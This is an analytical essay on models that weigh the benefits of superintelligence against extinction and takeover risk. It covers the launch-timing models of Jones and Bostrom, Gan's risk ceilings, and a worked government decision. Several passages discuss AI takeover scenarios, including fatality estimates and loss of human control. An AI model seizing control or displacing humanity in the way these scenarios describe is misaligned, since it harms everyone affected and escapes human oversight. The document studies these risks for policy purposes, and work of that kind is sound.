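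Delay is harder to justify if humanity's expected future is shorter. If every later century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about 10,000 more years, and the same percentage point of risk reduction would be worth about 120 years of delay. The formula also assumes that humanity faces no other dangers while it waits.

### Consumption and longer lives

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He wrote it before his paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the rate in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live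 at the new standard for ever:

Consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.10 × T)

Chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × T)

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing a year of life, an expected loss equal to 6% of a year's consumption. At first, the gain exceeds the loss. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

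How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which Jones represents with γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit.

| γ | Best number of years to use AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
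| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, it is worth accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the best policy is never to start, whatever the value of γ, because another year of AI then brings a loss of 12% and still a gain of only 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

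Poorer people have more to gain. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. If the AI poses a 2% risk of extinction each year, that person would want to run it for about five years, with a total risk of 10%, while the average American would want to switch it off. Both would face the same risk, so a government has to decide whose values to use.

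Jones's second model also allows AI to lengthen lives. Society either adopts AI and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Jones adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is worthwhile.

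| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When welfare has an upper limit, even infinite consumption justifies little extinction risk, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the limit. Longer lives justify much more. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, since both change people's chance of being alive. Even if extra consumption had no value, halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would justify a 25% risk of extinction at his discount rate.

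Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Jones explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population for all time, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

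These high figures come from comparing building AI now with never building it. Someone who hardly discounts the future would lose very little by waiting a century for the same increase in lifespan, and would gain a great deal if the wait made extinction less likely. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further, and then do the kind of calculation in his paper.

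### Counting only people now alive

In 2003 Bostrom observed that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because many of those people might die before the benefits arrived. He develops this case in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, where he compares building AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

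His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

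(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below 97.1%. Population size doesn't appear in the calculation. As on an equivalence view, the end of humanity counts for nothing beyond the deaths.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

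Discounting future years also greatly reduces the gain from living longer. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and an expected 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. Bostrom also considers that each extra year of life may be worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that could double their remaining years. Drawing on health economics research, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling the length multiplies the value by only 1.67.

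The table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year worth the same | 97% |
| Extra years worth less and less | 93% |
| 3% discounting | 44% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after AI | 72% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, extra years worth less | 61% |

### How long to wait

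A government can also launch later, after safety research has made a disaster less likely. In Bostrom's timing model, AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best moment to launch is when another year of research would reduce the risk by less than the wait would cost in ordinary deaths. This happens when the remaining risk is

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

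Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which AI risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk is already below the level in the formula, the best choice is to launch at once.

| Risk if launched today | Safety improves 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
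| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| Risk remaining at launch after a wait | 69% | 19% | 3% |

Most of the waits are short. In the last row, where safety improves by 10% a year, the model's optimal launch date comes while there is still almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If safety improves more slowly, the risk at launch is even higher, because waiting reduces it too slowly to be worthwhile for people alive today.

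Discounting at 3% lengthens most of the optimal delays. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the optimal delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. It falls to 6.7 years if life after AI is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

Bostrom also divides the wait into the time before anyone can build the system and a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or years, and it can even be worth speeding up the first stage to reach the pause sooner.

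When researchers can test the finished system, there may be no single best launch date. In another version of the model, riskier systems are more likely to fail each test, so the best policy is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Better medicine would also justify waiting longer. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a very safe launch, because most of them would still be alive to benefit from it.

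The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Policies that give priority to the worst-off would therefore usually favor an earlier date. Bostrom considers one view that would favor a later date, that life adds little value after about 70 years, but he thinks people hold it mainly because old age now so often brings illness and loneliness.

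### Objections and replies

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, describes Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his own views on AI, but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He calls its restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause", because if anyone objects to the conclusions, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

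He also argues that the model misrepresents the people it counts, because many of them care about future generations. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom doesn't discuss.

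In reply to similar criticism from readers, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it can help to work out the implications of one part at a time. He also argues that voters and governments give far more weight to existing citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now. The paper discusses concern for others only when they are already alive. Concern for grandchildren may lead people to prefer a later launch, and concern for parents an earlier one, so he expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

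Suppose existing people value humanity's survival as highly as their own remaining lives. In the simplest model, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 94%, because the 1,400-year life expectancy outweighs almost everything else. With 3% discounting, the limit falls from 44% to 28%. A model that counts only people now alive can therefore include their concern for humanity's future, and the result depends on how strong that concern is.

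Another reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. Then a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 more years of life. Today that would mean killing about 7.95 billion people to benefit 246 million, which most people would think monstrous. The reader argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 246 million could rebuild, like the survivors of Parfit's 99% war.

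Jones raises the same problem about his own model, in which the death of a tenth of the population counts the same as a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people think we should count the two differently, and that doing so could lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is morally acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, even if everyone started with the same chance. The reader answered that the more detailed models have the same problem. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, launching at the best time still carries a 32% risk, which scores the same as killing 2.6 billion people.

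Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology progress gives a reason to reject the lottery. It does less to justify the launch, which is also a deliberate act that exposes billions of people to death. His point about life expectancy is more convincing, but it limits what a government can learn from the models. A government can use them to find the launch date that gives people the most years of life on average, but it must still decide whether that average justifies the risk.

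Other readers objected that the models leave out results worse than death. The same medicine that kept people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them alive in misery. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the condition would become

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40

and the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom mentions the opposite possibility, that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of humanity. The acceptable chance of misalignment could then be even higher than his limit.

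### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Delaying advanced AI by a year would allow however many of those deaths AI would have prevented, from none to all 62 million. The same delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the value of the whole future, even if we assume that nothing of value happens during that year.

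| What the decision-maker counts | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in existential risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 62 million lives, or 0.76% | About 0.76 percentage points |
| A future of 10,000 years | One part in 10,000 | About 0.01 points |
| A future of a billion years | One part in a billion | About 0.0000001 points |

The first row assumes that the existential catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who counts only present lives needs a risk reduction more than seven million times as large as someone who expects a billion-year future does.

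Bostrom's timing model makes short delays look much more harmful than they are, because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year when the current rate is 0.76%. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that about 200 million people will die next year, more than three times the real number. Most people are young enough that their risk of dying is low now and rises later. With the real rate in his formula and safety improving by 10% a year, the AI risk at which people should stop waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. This figure holds only for a launch in the next few years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

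This matters for proposals such as the call for slower AI development that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made in September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports Amodei's argument that slowing down could give a year or two for safety work. That work would include making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised both Amodei and Bostrom for wanting to press ahead.

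During a two-year delay in building advanced AI, 124 million people would die of ordinary causes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and safety work would lower that risk by a tenth each year. After two years the risk would be 8.1%, and the fall of 1.9 percentage points would save an expected 156 million people now alive. The delay would be worthwhile even for someone who gave no weight to future generations. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 400 million people would die during the delay, and it would look like a mistake.

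The margin is narrow and disappears if the extra time improves safety by less than this. Someone who counts the whole future would approve of the delay even if it reduced the risk by much less. The two would also disagree if the danger were a takeover that killed nobody.

Even for someone who counts the whole future, delaying superintelligence does harm if other dangers continue. If nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats carry an existential risk of 1% a century, and superintelligence would remove it, each year of delay adds 0.01 percentage points of risk. That expected loss is 100,000 times as large as losing one year of a billion-year future. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs these continuing dangers against the one-off risk of building superintelligence.

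Under these assumptions, if AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best policy for the whole future is to wait about 44 years, until the risk is below 0.1%. In Bostrom's timing model for people now alive, the best policy is to launch immediately, because 10% is below the model's 19% threshold for launching.

### If AI systems replaced humanity

The argument for long delays assumes that a failed launch would destroy nearly all the value of the future. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AI successors may preserve that value, which would give a utilitarian less reason to wait. Häggström calls people who favour replacing humanity "AI successionists", and notes that Bostrom's case for an early launch doesn't rely on their view.

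If the successors would preserve a share s of the future's value, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point justifies a delay (1 − s) times as long as if they preserved none. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years would fall to 5 million if they preserved half the value, and would still be 1,000 years if they preserved 99.99% of it.

The argument therefore makes a practical difference to a utilitarian only if the successors' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. If nobody can tell which would be better, the possible gains and losses might roughly cancel out, and the benefits of AI to people now alive could be decisive. But the stakes are so large that even a small belief that humanity's future would be better, if only by one part in a million, would make a percentage point less risk worth a ten-year delay.

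One reply is that the AI successors might have no experiences. If there is a 50% chance of this, and they would otherwise preserve all of humanity's potential, the expected loss from a takeover is half of that potential. The successors might also build a world full of suffering. A delay could also help by giving researchers time to learn which AI systems can feel and to influence what AI systems value.

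On a person-affecting view, happy successors don't make up for the deaths of the people they replace. Barnett's argument can therefore weaken the impersonal case for delay, but it gives people alive today no reason to accept a higher risk of death.

### Ceilings on risk

Some proposals would cap the risk from AI without calculating how much risk its benefits justify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors should hold each leading AI company to an existential risk of at most 1% a month. A company that approached the limit would have to slow down or make its systems safer.

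Gan studies whether a regulator could promise both a limit like this and a limit on delay. Delaying too long might let a rival take the lead, so in his main scenario no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

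The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times.
3. If all the company's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 30 months available, 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and somewhat more than that in practice, because the company also has to build the system.

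In Gan's solution, the company does safety research first and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. The supply of computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, and can put the rest into safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

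Gan separates the danger of creating a more powerful AI system from the danger of running the existing one. Spreading the same progress over more months leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second, so slowing down is safer only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

Gan doesn't convert risk and lost services into a common unit, but the figures for ordinary deaths make the delay easy to judge. At most 0.76% of people now alive would die because of the delay, which reduces the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points. If even one in fifty of the catastrophes it prevents would have killed everyone, the delay saves more lives than are lost to it. Someone who counts only existing people and someone who counts the whole future should therefore both approve of it, as long as the scenario's estimates are roughly right.

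A monthly limit can still allow a lot of risk over time. A risk of exactly 1% a month gives a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's plan has a lower total risk because the monthly risk is well below the limit for much of that time.

The regulator also has to set its limits before it knows how productive safety research will be. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to exceed one of its limits. To choose between a higher monthly risk and a longer delay, it would need to decide how much delay it would accept to avoid a percentage point of risk.

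## One AI decision calculated in each measure

Suppose a government must approve or refuse an AI system that would help prevent wars and pandemics but might also take over the world. We invented the probabilities in the table to keep the arithmetic simple. The world has 8.2 billion people. We assume that at most one of the three events happens, so we can add up their expected losses.

| Event | Chance without the system | Chance with it |
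|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills 10% of people | 10% | 5% |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| AI takeover that kills everyone | 0 | 0.3% |

The first two rows include a benefit that many of the system's supporters expect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who argued that advanced AI would deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

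### Deaths and life years

The expected deaths are:

Without the system = 82 million + 8.2 million = 90.2 million

With the system = 41 million + 4.1 million + 24.6 million = 69.7 million

The system saves an expected 20.5 million lives, so a government that counted only deaths would approve it. Nearly all the benefit comes from halving the chance of the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

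The takeover might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually control, so even a slight concern for people might be enough. They might still kill many people while seizing power. A much more pessimistic commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that the systems would care even a little. If half of humanity died in the takeover, expected deaths with the system would fall to 57.4 million. The loss of potential might change much less, because Redwood Research expects the future to be much worse after a takeover even if people survive it.

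The 20.5 million lives equal 0.82 billion life years, using Bostrom's round figure of 40 remaining years per person. If the system also improved medicine enough to give everyone one extra healthy year, that would add 8.2 billion life years, ten times as much. By this measure, a fairly modest medical advance matters more than the system's entire effect on the risk of catastrophe.

The result also depends on who dies. Suppose the recoverable catastrophe is a pandemic that mainly kills old people, who have 10 years left on average. Halving its probability then saves 410 million life years, and halving the extinction risk saves another 164 million. The takeover loses 984 million. Without the medical benefit, the system would save lives but lose life years. The life years saved and lost would be equal if the pandemic's victims had 20 years left on average.

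### Existential risk

The probability of existential catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 0.35%, so a government that used only this measure would refuse the system. Halving the chance of a disaster that kills 820 million people does not change the result, because humanity survives that disaster with most of its potential.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) had earlier calculated net risk entirely in this measure. He estimated that each year of delay in developing superintelligence would give researchers time to cut its risk by about one percentage point, while dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids would add only about 0.003 points. If these were the only other dangers, he concluded, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much extra risk. But he put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% this century,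 close to the 10% he took from Ord for AI, so he didn't recommend such a long wait.

The 1,000-year figure shows how much this measure can leave out. If Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war applied to every century, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such war during the 1,000-year wait. McAleese's total includes only the small fraction of those wars that would destroy humanity's potential.

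### Potential and its break-even values

Calculating the expected loss of potential requires two more numbers. Let d be the lasting damage from the recoverable catastrophe and L the loss from the takeover, both measured on the scale where painless extinction is 1. Then

Expected loss without the system = 0.1 × d + 0.001

Expected loss with the system = 0.05 × d + 0.0005 + 0.003 × L

If d is 2% and L is 1, the loss is 0.30% without the system and 0.45% with it. The government should still refuse, but the system makes the loss only 1.5 times as large, whereas it made existential risk 3.5 times as large. Two thirds of the loss without the system comes from the catastrophe that humanity survives.

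To find where the decision changes, we set the two losses equal and solve for d:

d = 0.06 × L − 0.01

The system protects potential only if the lasting damage is greater than this.

| Loss from takeover, L | What it could mean | Break-even lasting damage, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | AI successors preserve half the value of the future | 2% |
| 1 | The takeover is as bad as painless extinction | 5% |
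| 2 | The takeover leads to a future worse than extinction | 11% |

At an L of 1, the government should approve the system only if a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would destroy more than 5% of its long-term potential. That threshold seems high, because the 2% used here already matches the earlier estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, and Europe recovered from the Black Death after losing a much larger share of its people. At an L of 2, the case for the system is even weaker.

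The case is much stronger if AI successors would have valuable lives. Four of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argued that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth. If L is below about 0.17, the system protects long-term potential even when humanity would recover completely from the other catastrophe. Someone who thinks the successors are equally likely to preserve all of that potential or none of it should set L to 0.5. With d at 2%, the two choices would then be exactly equal.

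This calculation leaves out the possibility that the system makes the future better when nothing goes wrong, for example through better institutions or scientific discoveries that people would never have made without it. With d at 2% and L at 1, a permanent improvement of about 0.15% in the value of the future would cancel the extra loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares futures with and without AI that can do all human work, finds that extreme abundance can make up for the risk of extinction only if there is no upper limit to the welfare people can enjoy at any one time. But that result may not apply to a takeover risk as low as 0.3%, where a much smaller gain would be enough.

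### Adding deaths to lost potential

The death count favours the system, and the loss of potential counts against it. To combine them, let N be the number of future lives that humanity's potential represents, and count each future life as equal to a present one. With d at 2% and L at 1, the system saves 20.5 million people now alive and costs 0.15% of N. The two are equal when

N = 20.5 million ÷ 0.0015 = about 13.7 billion

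The government should refuse the system if more future lives than this are at stake. For other values of d and L, the threshold is

N = 20.5 million ÷ (0.003 × L − 0.05 × d − 0.0005)

If the number in brackets is zero or negative, the system doesn't reduce potential, so no number of future lives counts against it.

A threshold of 13.7 billion is low, at less than twice today's population and below even the low-fertility projection of 20–30 billion future births. In Thorstad's simple model, which assumes 10 billion people alive at any time, the extinction risk would have to be about 48% in every later century to bring the expected number down to 13.7 billion.

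HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to weigh future costs and benefits, assumes a 1% catastrophic risk. If this were the yearly chance of extinction, humanity would last about 100 more years on average, which means at most 12.5 billion lives with the same population. The government would then approve the system by a small margin. But that rate is ten times the Stern Review's, and a figure meant for discounting ordinary projects is a poor forecast of how long humanity will last.

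For most population estimates, the harder question is how much weight to give possible people. The table shows the smallest weight, relative to that of a person alive today, at which the government should refuse the system.

| Future lives at stake | Weight at which the decision changes |
|---|---|
| 25 billion | 55% |
| 1.25 × 10^12 | 1.1% |
| 10^14 | 0.014% |
| 10^16 | 0.00014% |

Someone who gives possible people no weight should approve the system whatever the population estimate. For anyone else, the estimate can determine the decision, since at 10^16 lives even a weight of one in 100,000 is enough to justify refusing it.

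The threshold also changes with the benefits to people now alive. If the takeover killed nobody but still destroyed all of humanity's potential, the system would save 45.1 million lives, and the threshold would rise to about 30 billion. One extra healthy year for everyone would raise it more, to about 75 billion lives, counting in life years and assuming future people live for 80 years. At that threshold, someone who expected 25 billion more people would approve the system, but someone who expected 10^12 would still refuse it.

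### Which inputs reverse the decision

The probability of takeover can change the result in every measure. The table gives the highest probability at which the system would still be the better choice, with everything else unchanged.

| Measure | Break-even chance of takeover | Decision at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.55% | Approve |
| Life years, with one extra healthy year for everyone | 3.05% | Approve |
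| Existential risk | 0.05% | Refuse |
| Potential, with d at 2% and L at 1 | 0.15% | Refuse |

Forecasters' estimates differ by more than the gap between most of these rows. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI, and at that probability each measure leads to the same decision as before. At the specialists' estimate of 3%, the system would also increase expected deaths, and only the extra healthy year would still justify it.

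Whether the system saves lives overall also depends on how much it reduces other dangers. It has to cut both existing risks by at least 27%. Protecting potential is much harder, because the takeover risk adds an expected loss of 0.3%, the same as the two existing dangers cause together when d is 2%. The system would then have to remove both dangers completely just to break even.

The definition of existential risk can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose AI successors preserve 40% of the future's value, so L is 0.6. If an event must destroy 90% of potential to count as an existential catastrophe, the takeover doesn't count, and the system appears to halve existential risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. Yet the expected loss of potential rises from 0.30% to 0.33%.

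Some inputs change only the size of the difference. Doubling every probability in the example would double the lives saved and the potential lost, but the threshold would stay at 13.7 billion. Using 30 remaining years per person instead of 40 would reduce the life years saved by a quarter, provided the same average applies to the victims of every event. A higher value of a statistical life would increase the monetary value of saving 20.5 million lives but would not turn it into a loss.

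Discounting belongs in this group only if all the dangers are equally far in the future. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, uses a discount rate of 1.5% a year for effects on life and health. At that rate, the system stops being worthwhile on a death count if the deaths it prevents would have come more than about 41 years after the deaths from takeover.

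### Reporting the calculation

A government could publish the four results side by side:

| Measure | Without the system | With the system | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 90.2 million | 69.7 million | Approve |
| Expected life years lost, at 40 per death | 3.61 billion | 2.79 billion | Approve |
| Existential risk | 0.10% | 0.35% | Refuse |
| Expected potential lost, with d at 2% and L at 1 | 0.30% | 0.45% | Refuse |

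British officials already have to report more than one number, because HM Treasury says a single summary figure isn't enough to judge whether a proposal is good value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates this with an invented choice between ways of reducing pollution. Investing in new technology has the highest net value, at £60 million, but the officials in the example prefer to expand an existing clean-up team, worth £55 million, because the technology is riskier.

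Any combined total should come with its exchange rate, so that readers can decide whether they agree with it and substitute their own. In the AI example, the break-even rate is 137 million deaths for each 1% of potential lost.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) prices human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two methods, one of which values a life at $50,000. Divided among 8.2 billion people, the total is about $66,000 each. At the $14.2 million per life that American transport officials use, the same deaths would cost about $116,000 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Readers can make this correction because the playbook states the value it used, but anyone who quoted only the total would hide the assumption.

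Showing a result with and without contested weights also helps. When British officials give extra weight to benefits for poorer households, HM Treasury requires them to present the unweighted figures as well. A government assessing the AI system could likewise give one total that counts only people alive now and another that includes future people.

Break-even values, which HM Treasury calls switching values, are a standard part of this kind of report. In another of its examples, a project costs £2 million to set up, and its benefits exceed its other costs by £2.582 million. The set-up cost could therefore rise to £2.582 million before the project stopped being worthwhile. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2014) describes a similar test, in which regulators who can't estimate a rule's benefits work out how high those benefits would have to be to justify the rule.

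A break-even value is useful only if someone can judge whether the true value is probably above or below it. The Treasury asks officials to make that judgement from past evidence. For d, they could at least compare the 5% threshold with what happened after earlier wars and plagues. They have no comparable evidence for L, because nobody has seen an AI takeover, and no evidence can determine how much weight possible people deserve. The report should therefore give the decision for several values of L and of that weight.

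Publishing the assumptions can also make disagreements easier to settle. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California between oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies. Once a model had focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which became law. Disputes about AI may be harder to resolve because the parties can disagree about whether future people count at all. Two officials who reached opposite decisions about this system could still find out whether they disagreed about the chance of takeover, the lasting damage, the value of AI successors or the weight of future lives.

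*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also recommends using probability distributions for uncertain quantities. A separate range for each input isn't enough here, because some inputs may rise together. Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to contain 10 billion or 1 trillion lives, and a takeover would destroy half the value of the smaller future and all of the larger one. The average loss from a takeover is then 502.5 billion lives. Multiplying the average L of 0.75 by the average population of 505 billion gives only about 379 billion, which makes the system look safer than it is.
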